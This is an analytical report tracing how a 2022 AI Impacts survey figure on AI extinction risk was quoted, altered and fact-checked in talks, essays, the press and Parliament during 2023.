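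When Harris came back to the figure, he used it this time to counter a reassurance that listeners might fall back on, that the best people in AI safety believe the technology can be built safely. But AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning authors in general, and had not asked them whether a safe method exists. Someone could believe that one does and still see a 10% chance that companies will fail to use it.

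The figure also concerns a danger that the speakers said they were not there to discuss. Raskin described an "AGI apocalypse", in which an artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) becomes smarter than people, improves itself and grants a wish in a disastrous way. He called this a real concern, but the talk was about how fast companies were putting language models into products such as Snapchat, and the harms the speakers listed included scams, blackmail and mass persuasion. The control question is about future advanced systems that people cannot control, which is much closer to Raskin's AGI scenario than to a chatbot in a messaging app.

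They mainly proposed slowing public releases while research continued. That might prevent many of the harms they listed. But a system nobody can control could be dangerous before any company releases it, and the survey answers don't show how much slower releases would reduce that risk.

The Center for Humane Technology published the talk as a podcast episode on 24 March and listed the claim first among the episode's "major takeaways". The blog Boing Boing recommended the talk a week later, and the video went up on YouTube on 5 April. Harris urged his followers to share it on 13 April, and Techdirt notes that his Twitter thread promoting the talk included a picture of a crashed aeroplane. The Center reports 3.6 million views. Many viewers probably did not watch the whole hour, but the claim appeared in the opening clip, within the first minute.

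### The NBC interview and the essay

Television viewers heard a version of the claim before either recording came out. TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Contributors Warn NBC News’ Lester Holt* announced that Harris and Raskin would appear on NBC Nightly News on a Wednesday. In *The Unregulated Dangers of A.I*, written on Friday 24 March, Hummel (2023) confirms that the interview had aired that Wednesday, 22 March.

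Lester Holt, the programme's anchor, told viewers that Raskin had pointed to a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI could eventually lead to an extremely bad outcome like human extinction. When Holt asked him where he stood, Raskin said he did not know. Raskin then asked Holt to imagine boarding an aeroplane when 50% of the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. "Leave me at the gate!" Holt replied.

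Holt's wording resembles the summary of the outcomes question on the AI Impacts results page. He or his producers may have taken it from there or from earlier press reports that used the same question. Raskin then made the claim less cautious in his comparison by rounding "nearly half" up to half and replacing an extremely bad outcome with the death of everyone on board. NBC News' written story about the interview, *The tech watchdog that raised alarms about social media*, omits the survey.

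The New York Times published the essay on 24 March, the same day as the podcast. Harris and Raskin wrote it with Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*, and the print edition carried it under the headline "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us". The three writers opened with the aeroplane, asked readers whether they would board it, and then described the survey, so readers already had a plane crash in mind when they reached the figure. They concluded that the companies building "today's large language models" were racing to put all of humanity on that plane, although the survey had asked about future AI.

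The table compares the three versions with the survey.

| Part of the claim | Talk, 9 March | NBC, 22 March | Essay, 24 March | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | "AI researchers" | AI researchers | "Top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies | People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 |
| How many | Not given | Not given | "Over 700" | Control question 162, broad question 149, outcomes question 559 |
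| Event | Extinction | An extremely bad outcome like extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Control and broad: extinction or similar disempowerment. Outcomes: an "extremely bad" effect, with extinction as an example |
| Cause | "Our inability to control AI" | AI | Future AI systems | Control: human inability to control future advanced AI. Broad: future AI advances. Outcomes: HLMI |
| Period | Not given | "Eventually" | Not given | Control and broad: none. Outcomes: "in the long run" |
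| Share who gave 10% or more | Half | Nearly half | Half | Control: just over half or more. Broad: under half. Outcomes: 48% |
| Closest question | Control | Outcomes | Broad | – |

NBC's version is the most accurate. It gives the correct share for the outcomes question, presents extinction as an example of the event, and reflects the question's long-run wording. It omits the number of responses and the assumption that HLMI will exist, but adds nothing false.

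The talk gives the right share of respondents for the control question and roughly the right cause. Its main error is leaving out disempowerment, which makes an estimate for extinction or disempowerment look like an estimate for extinction alone. It also shortens "future advanced AI systems" to "AI", so an audience that had just heard about ChatGPT could easily have thought the question was about systems already in use.

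The essay corrects the talk's biggest error by including disempowerment, in brackets, alongside extinction. But it gives the cause as "future A.I. systems", which matches the broad question. The median answer to that question was 5%, not 10%.

The page the authors cited reported what researchers thought about AI in general, so the authors didn't need to infer it. They may have thought changing the cause was harmless, because people with consistent beliefs would rate the wider cause at least as likely as the narrower one.

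The description of the respondents is harder to defend. AI Impacts did not select people for eminence or for working at a leading company. Some respondents may have fitted the description, but it makes the whole group sound like senior insiders. Putting "half of those surveyed" right after "over 700" also implies that more than 350 people gave 10% or higher, when at most 74 did on the broad question.

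The online essay linked to the survey's results page, so any reader could have found most of these errors. The AI Impacts page lists who received the survey and shows the broad and control questions one after the other with their medians, but omits the number of answers to each. The two speakers now had two versions of the claim in circulation. The podcast page, published the same day as the essay, still used the talk's wording, which was about extinction from a loss of control, while the essay referred to extinction or disempowerment from AI in general.

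The Daily Beast reports that the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris about the survey in an interview. She said it had about 150 responses and had not been peer reviewed, and he answered, "Don't trust one survey." He probably said this after the essay had appeared, because Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023) reran the interview on 2 June and described it as recent. The Daily Beast instead says that he co-wrote the essay weeks after the interview, which would mean that he ignored his own advice. Even if the essay came first, his answer is a
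 poor defence of it, because the essay cites one survey in its second paragraph.

### The aeroplane

Harris, Raskin and Harari used the aeroplane to show how large a 10% risk is. Nobody accepts a one in ten chance of dying when they board a flight, though people often treat those odds as small in other settings. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) puts the highest yearly risk that industry routinely accepts from a single source at, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death, which is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. A 10% risk is a thousand times as large. If the survey's respondents overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the true figure would be 0.1%, which is still ten times that level and for an event that could kill everyone. The aeroplane comparison therefore works well for showing that the risk is large, because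 it doesn't depend on the exact number.

However, a flight lasts a few hours, while the control question has no time limit. A total risk of 10% spread evenly over about 1,050 years would be 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as the industrial limit. That limit is for one person's death, so people might reasonably demand a much lower risk of extinction. But the respondents did not say that humanity faces the whole 10% at once, as the passenger in the comparison does.

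The comparison also misdescribes the survey respondents. The essay likens them to the engineers "who built" a plane, whom passengers would expect to know its faults. The respondents had published conference papers on many subjects, and nobody had yet built the systems they were asked about.

Mathias Sundin's objection that only 4% of the people invited to the survey had answered the question also applies to the aeroplane comparison. If few engineers have given an estimate, nobody should tell passengers what half of all the engineers think. Random assignment of questions explains most of the gap between 4% and the survey's 17% response rate, but 83% of the people invited still did not reply. If, as an extreme case, all of them would have answered 0%, only about 9% of those invited would put the risk at 10% or more, and the median would be zero. The average estimate would still be about 3.5%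 (17% of the control question's mean of 20.5%), and few people would board a plane with a 3.5% chance of crashing. Sundin's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim about half the engineers, but it does much less to weaken the argument against boarding.

That conclusion depends more on whether the estimates mean anything. The day after the essay appeared, Noah Giansiracusa, an academic who writes about technology, called the comparison "wildly misleading" in a Twitter thread (Giansiracusa, 2023). He said flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". He also argued that airlines gain nothing by calling flying dangerous, while AI experts benefit if people think their technology is immensely powerful.

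The argument about incentives is weaker than the one about data. Many people who publish at the conferences have no AI product to sell, and those who do may also have reasons to play down its dangers. The lack of data is a real difference, and it means the 10% is not a measured failure rate, but it does not make the plane safe. *the rhetoric of ruin* (2026), a blog post, changes the story so that the airline's chief executive tells passengers that any plane might fall out of the sky and that the company can't estimate the odds. Most passengers would find that at least as alarming as 10%. The reply works only if there is good reason to think a disaster is possible at all, which many critics of the survey dispute.

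Another objection is that engineers find and repair faults before a new aircraft carries passengers, so an early warning about a design is normal and doesn't mean that people will fly in it unrepaired. Harris and Raskin answered in the talk that manufacturers test aeroplanes and drugs before the public uses them, while AI companies were releasing systems whose abilities their own engineers could not predict. They wanted the makers to show that a system was safe before release. The survey question asked how likely a catastrophe was and did not tell respondents to assume that nobody would try to prevent it, so a respondent who expected engineers to fix most of the problems should already have allowed for that in the 10%.

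The case for testing AI doesn't depend on the 10% figure, just as a regulator can require tests of an aircraft without first asking its engineers for the odds of a crash. Giansiracusa rejected the estimates but wrote "Amen to this!!" about the essay's demand that powerful AI not spread faster than societies can safely absorb it.

The aeroplane analogy also leaves out what people might gain from the trip. A traveller who expects only a holiday should refuse a 10% risk of death, but someone flying to receive the only treatment for a fatal disease might accept it. On average, the survey's respondents thought an extremely good long-run effect was more likely than an extremely bad one. Harari and colleagues mention possible cures for cancer and solutions to the climate crisis, but argue that such benefits are worthless if the foundations of society collapse. Their argument is a reason to give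 extinction far more weight than an ordinary loss, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or who may accept it for everyone else. Harris was more persuasive on the question of who decides when he objected, in the talk, to five people at five companies putting humanity on the plane.

Later writers used the plane comparison with estimates that suit it better. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) asked whether readers would board a plane at the odds given by AI's own makers, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had put the risk at 10–25%. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Unlike the 2022 figure, Hubinger's estimate comes from someone who works at a leading AI company and covers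 a fixed period. But it is one person's judgement, with no more data behind it, as Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then gives the deadline as 2030, which shortens his decade to about four years.

The aeroplane analogy is now used without the survey. On 30 November 2026, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, applied it to a Nobel laureate's estimate of 10 to 20% and used the lower number in the title.

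## Copies in the press and in politics, after the essay and through 2023

### Quotations of the essay and the talk

Parts of the New York Times essay appeared elsewhere within days. On 27 March 2023, a political blog reprinted its opening as *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), including the aeroplane analogy, the "over 700 top academics and researchers" and the 10% figure. The reprint added no errors of its own but repeated the essay's errors about who had answered the survey and what they had been asked. It cited only The New York Times.

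Toby Shapshak, a South African technology journalist, wrote a column about the essay for the Financial Mail, which Stuff republished on 17 April. He described a survey of "700 AI academics and researchers", leaving out the leading AI companies, which happened to make the description more accurate. He then quoted the essay's sentence about half of those surveyed, so his readers would have thought that 700 people had answered the question, when about 150 had. The column credits the statistic to the essay and begins by comparing Harari's writing to the voice of the world's conscience, so the statistic gained credibility from the reputation of a historian who had no part in the survey.

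Others copied the claim from the talk. BroBible, an American site about sport and popular culture, published *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, apparently in April. The story quotes Harris's sentence accurately, but the headline omits the 10%. Taken literally, the headline is too weak, because anyone who gives an event a probability above zero believes it could happen, and about three quarters of the people who answered the outcomes question gave the worst outcome more than 0%. But because the headline gives no probability, readers could also take it to mean that half of researchers expect extinction, which the survey does not support.

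### Tegmark's asteroid

On 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in an essay for Time, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then wrote that, according to a recent survey, half of AI researchers saw "at least 10% chance" of human extinction from AI. Further down, he attributed this view to "half of all AI researchers". He linked to the AI Impacts results page both times but gave neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. He later defended his wording against critics.

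It is unclear which survey question he had in mind. If it was the control question, he left out disempowerment and widened the cause from a loss of control to AI in general. If it was the outcomes question, he rounded 48% up to half and treated extinction as the outcome being asked about, when it was only an example of an "extremely bad" effect. The headings and summary on the AI Impacts results page may have encouraged either mistake.

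Quoting the control question in full, including disempowerment, would have suited Tegmark's essay better than the shorter version did. Later in the essay he asks whether people should call it progress if they lose control of their destiny "like factory-farmed cows". That would be disempowerment without extinction, and he clearly regards it as a disaster. His main subject, a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human goals, is also close to the subject of the control question.

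The asteroid is a better comparison than the aeroplane in one respect. Astronomers do not build asteroids, so nobody will think the estimate comes from a manufacturer. But astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit, and their estimates converge as observations come in. In February 2025, the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell to almost nothing within days as telescopes tracked it. Astronomers with the same data would not stay split between 10% and zero for long. AI researchers have no comparable measurement, and their answers stayed far apart.

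Tegmark also complains that most AI researchers hardly mention superintelligence, and that denial of it is common even among experts. This seems to conflict with the claim that half of them see a 10% chance of extinction. Both could be true if researchers admit fears in a confidential survey that they do not voice at work. Many respondents may also have hardly thought about the subject before, as the LessWrong commenter had suggested. In that case their answers would be weaker evidence of alarm than the comparison with astronomers implies.

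Other writers then copied Tegmark. Futurism reported on his essay and quoted his sentence about the survey. An abstract of the essay in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography omits the survey and says that half of AI researchers "acknowledge" a probability of 10% or more, which presents their personal estimates as an established fact.

### The Economist and Fortune

The Economist had published a different number in its issue of 22 April, three days before Tegmark's essay. *How generative models could go wrong* (2023) named AI Impacts, dated the survey to August 2022 and reported that the typical respondent saw a 5% probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. This is the correct median for the outcomes question, and "typical respondent" is a good plain description of a median. The magazine left out the assumption that HLMI will exist and gave the number of researchers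 as more than 700, although 559 had answered that question.

The Economist's 5% sounds much milder than the essay's "half" and "10 percent", mostly because they summarize the same 559 answers differently. The median answer was 5%, and 48% of the answers were 10% or higher. A writer could honestly report either that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance or that nearly half see at least a 10% chance, and readers would probably come away with very different impressions.

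*Flooding The Zone With Shit* (2023), a blog post of 11 May, quoted The Economist's passage in full, including the name of AI Impacts and the misleading figure of 700. It also quoted an essay from the same issue, which called talk of existential risk from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "rather absurd". The Economist thus distinguished estimates about future machines from the chatbots of 2023, which Harari and colleagues had not done. The blogger accepted that a hostile superintelligence was worth considering, but thought misinformation from ordinary chatbots was a more urgent threat.

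In *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, a Fortune newsletter of 26 May, Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported the survey carefully but made two errors. He used the outcomes question, presented extinction as something an "extremely bad" impact could include, and added that a quarter of researchers had put the chance at zero, which few other writers mentioned. But he placed the respondents in "some of the most prominent A.I. labs", whereas AI Impacts had chosen them for publishing at two conferences. He also changed "at least 10%" to "greater than 10%", which makes his "about half" too high.

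Neither error affects Kahn's conclusion much. He wrote that he did not know who was right about the danger, and that any chance above zero would justify having at least a few smart people work on prevention. A reader who thought 20% of researchers were worried could accept that argument as easily as one who thought 50% were.

### Politics

Some political arguments about extinction did not use the survey. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, an essay Politico published on 8 May, Samuel Hammond (2023) called for a large government research programme on making AI safe. A blog's copy of the essay contains no survey figure. Hammond relied instead on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and on dates from the forecasting site Metaculus. He wrote that experts differ only over whether the risks are "unprecedentedly large or literally existential". This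 is a stronger statement about expert opinion than the claim itself, and it fits poorly with the survey, in which a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance.

No one is known to have quoted the claim in a legislature in 2023. The closest known example is from the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. The Lords debated the risks and regulation of advanced AI on 24 July, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that reproduces the official record. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who opened the debate, argued that governments should invest to guard against unlikely but very bad outcomes, as the economist Martin Weitzman had argued for climate change. Anyone with some reason to think a disaster is possible can make that argument without citing a poll of researchers.

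Later in the debate, Fairfax of Cameron (2023), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, asked whether people would get on a plane whose own designers put the chance of a crash at 5%. He called this a "well-known question" and used it to answer those who dismiss the danger as scaremongering. He did not mention any survey.

It is unclear where Lord Fairfax got the 5%. He may have misremembered the essay's 10%, or combined the essay's aeroplane analogy with the median that The Economist had reported. The median for the broad question is 5%, so his number summarises respondents' views on AI in general better than the essay's did. But in his version all the engineers agree on one estimate, while the survey's respondents disagreed widely.

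### Tracing the copies by their errors

The table lists ten texts from these months, nine with a version of the survey result and one with only the aeroplane.

| Date in 2023 | Writer or speaker | Wording | Source named | Question stated | Respondents stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* | Half see a 10% or greater chance | The New York Times | Extinction or disempowerment from future AI systems | Over 700 |
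| 17 April | Shapshak, in Stuff | Half see a 10% or greater chance | The New York Times essay | Extinction or disempowerment from future AI systems | 700 |
| April | BroBible | Half believe AI "could" cause extinction (headline); half see a 10% or greater chance (text) | Harris's talk | Extinction from inability to control AI | None |
| 22 April | The Economist | Typical respondent sees a 5% probability | AI Impacts | "Extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI | More than 700 |
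| 25 April | Tegmark | Half give at least a 10% chance | "A recent survey", with a link | Extinction from AI | None |
| After 25 April | Futurism | Half give at least a 10% chance | Tegmark | Extinction from AI | None |
| Undated | Abstract of Tegmark's essay | Half "acknowledge" a 10% or greater probability | Tegmark's essay | Extinction from AI | None |
| 11 May | *Flooding The Zone With Shit* | Typical respondent sees a 5% probability | The Economist | "Extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI | More than 700 |
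| 26 May | Kahn | About half see a greater than 10% chance; a quarter see none | "A 2022 survey" | "Extremely bad" impact of AI | None |
| 24 July | Fairfax of Cameron | Engineers give a plane a 5% chance of crashing | None | None | None |

Four of these passages give a number of respondents, and all four give the total who answered any part of the survey, about 700. None gives the number who answered the question it reports.

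Scholars of ancient texts work out who copied from whom by looking for mistakes that manuscripts share. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and made mistakes. When two manuscripts share a mistake that two people would be unlikely to make separately, one scribe probably copied the other, or both copied an earlier manuscript that already contained it. A shared correct word is weak evidence of how manuscripts are related, because each scribe could have taken it from a good copy.

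The method also works for statistics if the shared feature is unusual enough. The aeroplane is a good marker because nothing like it appears in the survey. Lord Fairfax's use of it points back to Harris, Raskin and Harari, although he could have heard it from one of many later speakers. The phrase "academics and researchers" is another good marker, because AI Impacts described its respondents as researchers who had published at two conferences. Shapshak's wording matches the essay's.

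A text that mentions 700 researchers could have taken the number from the essay or from AI Impacts' results page. The only number of respondents on that page was 738, so anyone who read it could make the essay's mistake independently. The Economist almost certainly did, because it also reported the name of AI Impacts and the 5% median, neither of which is in the text of the New York Times essay. A text that has both the 700 and the aeroplane comparison probably comes from the essay.

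Kahn's newsletter seems to draw on more than one source. Its statistic that a quarter of respondents answered zero must come from AI Impacts or from someone who had read its results, because neither the talk nor the essay mentions it. The phrase "prominent A.I. labs" resembles the essay's "leading artificial intelligence companies" and has no basis in the survey. Kahn may have had the essay's description in mind when he read the results, but a journalist who covers AI companies could also have made that mistake on his own.

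Three of the ten texts, those by Kahn, Tegmark and The Economist, therefore show signs that their writers consulted the survey itself. The evidence is weakest for Tegmark. He linked to the results page, and his "at least 10% chance" is closer to AI Impacts' wording than to the "10 percent or greater chance" of the talk and the essay, but he could have linked to the page after only a glance, and the phrase is common. The other seven writers probably took their versions from another person or publication, which five of them quote openly. The ten texts are not a random sample, so these numbers do not show what share of all copies came from the survey itself.

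Writers who consulted the source were also sometimes inaccurate. The Economist gave a misleading number of respondents, Kahn misdescribed who they were, and Tegmark changed the event they had been asked about.

### Information cascades

Writers on the spread of false beliefs often refer to information cascades, an idea the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch introduced in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). By their definition, a cascade occurs when someone's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to do the same regardless of their own information. The imitation is rational, which distinguishes it from mere conformity.

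In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint about whether it is worth adopting, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. Suppose each hint is right 60% of the time. The first person follows their hint. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the two hints cancel out. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even with an unfavourable hint, because the two choices together are stronger evidence than one hint. Later people therefore learn nothing about the third person's hint from that choice, so they are all in the same position as the third person.

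The choices of a long line of people can therefore contain very little information. If each hint is right 60% of the time, the model's formulas give about a 37% chance that the cascade settles on the wrong choice, compared with a 40% chance that one person acting alone would be wrong.

Some of this fits the spread of the claim. A busy journalist had good reason to trust a sentence that The New York Times had published, but repeating it gave later readers no new evidence about what researchers think. Time, Futurism and BroBible all depended on the same survey, though someone who saw the claim in all three might have taken them as separate confirmation.

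Other features of the model do not fit. People in the model cannot see the evidence behind earlier choices, but the survey's results were public, and both the online New York Times essay and Tegmark's essay linked to them. Most people who repeated the claim also had no private evidence to override, because they had never asked AI researchers for their estimates. Tegmark had firm views about the danger, but the claim agreed with them, so he didn't have to set them aside to repeat it.

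Bikhchandani and colleagues also argue that a little new public information can reverse a cascade, because the cascade rests on the hints of its first few members. The results page had been public for more than seven months when the essay appeared, yet the essay and the copies still misdescribed the survey. The page could correct the error only if readers consulted it, and most had no strong reason to click.

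The claim spread by a cascade in the loose sense that people believed it because others had said it, but probably not in the stricter sense of the 1992 paper. The paper's model also allows people only to adopt or reject a claim, whereas people changed this one as they repeated it, dropping a condition in one place and adding a group of company insiders in another.

### Citation distortion

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, studied how a statement can change and gain authority as people cite it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) examines the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is produced in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures them. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and 675 citations dealing with this belief and counted 220,553 separate paths of citations that supported it. Because a path can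 run through several papers, a few hundred citations can create hundreds of thousands of paths without any new experiment.

Greenberg described three main kinds of distortion. The first was citation bias, in which scientists mostly cited the studies that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened it. The second was amplification, in which papers without data of their own repeated the belief and became more sources to cite. The third was what he called "invention", which included turning a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it. He found the same distortions in grant applications.

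These ten texts show amplification, since they repeat the claim without adding new data about researchers' opinions. Futurism, for example, cited Tegmark just as Tegmark had cited AI Impacts. The abstract's use of the word "acknowledge" is a small example of invention, as is the essay's description of conference authors as top researchers behind the leading companies.

Citation bias is harder to establish. Most writers who quoted the 10% left out the 5% medians and the people who answered zero, and each omission made researchers seem more worried. But The Economist chose the 5%, and Kahn reported the zeros, so the selection did not always go one way. The omitted evidence was also on the same web page as the quoted figure, whereas the papers Greenberg studied left out separate studies with contrary findings.

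The claim about AI researchers also differs from the belief about beta amyloid in how it began. Greenberg concluded that citation had given the beta amyloid belief an authority that the evidence did not justify. The copies of the AI claim exaggerated whom the respondents represented and narrowed what they had been asked, but the claim began with a real survey result, in which about half of the people who answered the control question gave 10% or more.

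### The 36% figure

Just before Harris's statistic, BroBible reported that 36% of AI scientists in a survey from the previous year believed AI could "some day" cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. Like Harris's, this figure came from a 2022 survey and changed as the press repeated it.

The source is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey by Julian Michael and colleagues of people working on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. According to *Nuclear-level catastrophe*, a blog post of 23 February by the futurist David Wood (dw2, 2023), the survey ran in May and June 2022. Respondents had to have written at least two papers in the field in the previous three years, and 327 eligible people gave complete responses.

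Respondents rated their agreement with a statement that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems could, within this century, cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The 36% who agreed, about 118 of the 327, include people who only weakly agreed. Nobody had to give a probability, and people who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% or at 30% could all reasonably call it plausible.

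Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, a yearly review of the field, reprinted the results that April. *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023), a Fortune story of 10 April, credited the finding in its headline to "a new Stanford report". Bove had found the result there, but the credit left out who had done the survey. By 3 May, Fortune (2023) was calling it "a Stanford University survey" of AI and computer science researchers, although Stanford had not done the survey and the respondents were specialists in language technology, a much smaller field.

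Copies also changed the statement. Fortune's May story attributed the danger to entrusting important decisions to advanced AI, although the statement was not limited to advanced systems. BroBible replaced "this century" with "some day". An opinion on Improve the News, a site that presents opposing views of the news, described a third of researchers as "warning" of a major catastrophe, although they had only chosen an answer to a statement that the surveyors wrote.

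The misattribution to Stanford, like the essay's "top academics", made the evidence look more prestigious. The 36% was harder to misread in one respect, because it had no second percentage that people could confuse with the share of researchers. But the degree of concern was easier to misread, because "plausible" and "could" fit almost any level of it, and the headline's "nuclear-level catastrophe" was likely to suggest a high one.

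The two statistics in BroBible are in some tension, though a reader would probably take them as support for each other. Anyone who sees at least a 10% chance of human extinction should normally find a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, since the lesser disaster is easier to bring about. If language researchers had thought like the ESPAI respondents, about half of them or more would probably have agreed with the statement, but only 36% did. With 327 answers the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

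The wording may explain part of the difference. The NLP statement had a deadline of 2100 and was about decisions by AI systems, whereas the ESPAI extinction questions had no deadline and the outcomes question assumed that HLMI would exist. Language researchers may also have been less worried than other machine learning authors, or those who chose to answer ESPAI may have been more worried than their colleagues. Comparing the two surveys cannot separate these explanations, because both the questions and the groups surveyed were different.

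## Fact-checks and replies, from April 2023

### Who checked the claim

Two fact-checks of the claim were public by 26 April 2023, the day after Time published Tegmark's essay. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out in her newsletter that only 81 people had given a probability of 10% or more, and she did not find the survey convincing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted that count in an article for Techdirt. She had found in the survey's anonymised dataset that 149 people answered the broad question and 162 the control question, numbers that AI Impacts had left off its results page. She also objected that some respondents were students, that no journal had reviewed the survey, and that its funders had an interest in far-off dangers from AI.

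Mathias Sundin published a fact-check of the claim on 9 May in Warp News, a site for optimistic news about technology. He called it a factoid, which he defined as an invented or assumed statement presented as a fact. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford University, shared the article the next day, calling it "worth reading". Maria Gunther also examined the claim, in the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter.

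Other corrections came from readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum, many of whom worry about AI. One LessWrong commenter called Tegmark's sentence misleading as phrased, because it was true only of the 17% of invited people who had replied. Another asked readers to be careful with the details of the survey, since it might be their clearest short argument for taking the danger seriously. People who rely on a statistic have good reason to keep it accurate, because an opponent who finds an exaggeration may dismiss the rest of the argument.

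The published checks contain errors too. Sundin summed up the claim as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", and Weiss-Blatt at one point described it as half of them believing extinction is coming. Harris and Tegmark had said that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance, a much weaker claim. Weiss-Blatt also combined the talk and the New York Times essay into one quotation, so the talk appears to contain the phrase "over 700 top academics and researchers". She wrote that AI Impacts had contacted people who attended two conferences, when it had contacted people who published at them. Her counts of the answers are still correct.

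### The number of answers

The 81 people in Mitchell's count are half of 162, and the true number is almost certainly a little higher. A LessWrong reader who also opened the dataset counted 62 people, or 38% of the group, who had given 20% or more. The other people needed to reach half, about 20 of them, gave at least 10% but less than 20%.

Weiss-Blatt thought it a stretch to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers. Tegmark defended the sample by giving its margin of error as "± 4 percent". For 162 answers, 4 percentage points is one standard error, and the usual 95% margin is about 7.7 points. A random sample of 162 people from an evenly split population would miss the true share by more than 4 points about a third of the time, and by more than 7.7 points only one time in twenty. Four points would have been the right 95% margin for the outcomes question, which 559 people answered.

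Using the correct margin would not have weakened Tegmark's argument much, since a share of 42% is nearly as alarming as one of 46%. The bigger limitation is that the margin does not account for the possibility that worried researchers were more likely to reply.

According to Techdirt, a podcast host asked Grace whether anyone should pay attention to results that varied so much with the wording of the questions and with where respondents had studied. She replied that noisy answers can still be good evidence if you average them. But averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions. If most of the errors go the same way, the average will still be off, however many people answer.

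### The "4 percent response rate"

Sundin calculated his "response rate of 4 percent" by dividing the 162 answers to the control question by the 4,271 people invited. But 738 people (17%) replied to the survey, and the software never showed most of them that question.

AI Impacts had explained on its results page that participants received random subsets of the questions and that only a subset got one of the two extinction questions. Grace had also mentioned, when she announced the results in August 2022, that different people got the two questions. But neither explanation included the number of people who saw each question, so a reader who found only 162 answers in the dataset could easily assume that everyone else had skipped it. Weiss-Blatt avoided this mistake, writing that AI Impacts had asked only a small part of the respondents about extinction.

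Grace and colleagues later reported that more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. The control question had 162 answers, so by that figure fewer than 180 people saw it. The table shows how much the rate changes with the choice of numerator and denominator.

| Who is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 738 people who answered any part of the survey | 4,271 invited | 17% |
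| 536 people who finished the survey | 4,271 invited | 13% |
| 162 people who answered the control question | 4,271 invited | 4% |
| 162 people who answered the control question | Fewer than 180 who saw it | Over 90% |

The 4% depends on a choice AI Impacts made about the length of its questionnaire. If AI Impacts had shown the control question to half as many people, Sundin's method would have given about 2%, even though the same researchers would have taken part. The 17% is the right figure for judging whether the respondents resemble the people invited. A sceptic could fairly prefer 13%, because the extinction questions came near the end and some people had stopped answering by then.

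Response rates that low do occur. In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares its 2023 round with a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which was about 50% larger but had a true response rate of 4%.

Some people sympathetic to the survey made the same mistake. A LessWrong commenter noted that only 20% of respondents had answered the broad question, and treated the rest as non-responses. This misunderstanding is the first one listed in Grace's FAQ, which AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. She concedes there that the 2022 announcement was "terse" and that a fuller description might have prevented some of the confusion.

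### Students, peer review and funding

Weiss-Blatt is right that some of the respondents behind the 10% figure were students. Graduate students do much of the research in machine learning and are often listed first on its papers, so a survey of people who publish at the main conferences has to include them. Including them is not a mistake if "AI researchers" means people who do AI research. The objection is much stronger against the New York Times essay, which described the respondents as "top academics and researchers".

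Students would distort the result only if they answered differently from senior researchers. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. Students alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the 10%, although the finding concerns the outcomes question and a later group of respondents.

The lack of peer review was also a fair criticism in April 2023, although Weiss-Blatt went further and called it "not a coincidence". The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey, so reviewers had accepted the general method before the talk. In October 2025 the journal published the paper that covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, including the answers to the control question. Reviewers can check whether the analysis is sound and its limits are clearly stated, but they have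 no better way than anyone else to find out what nonrespondents believe.

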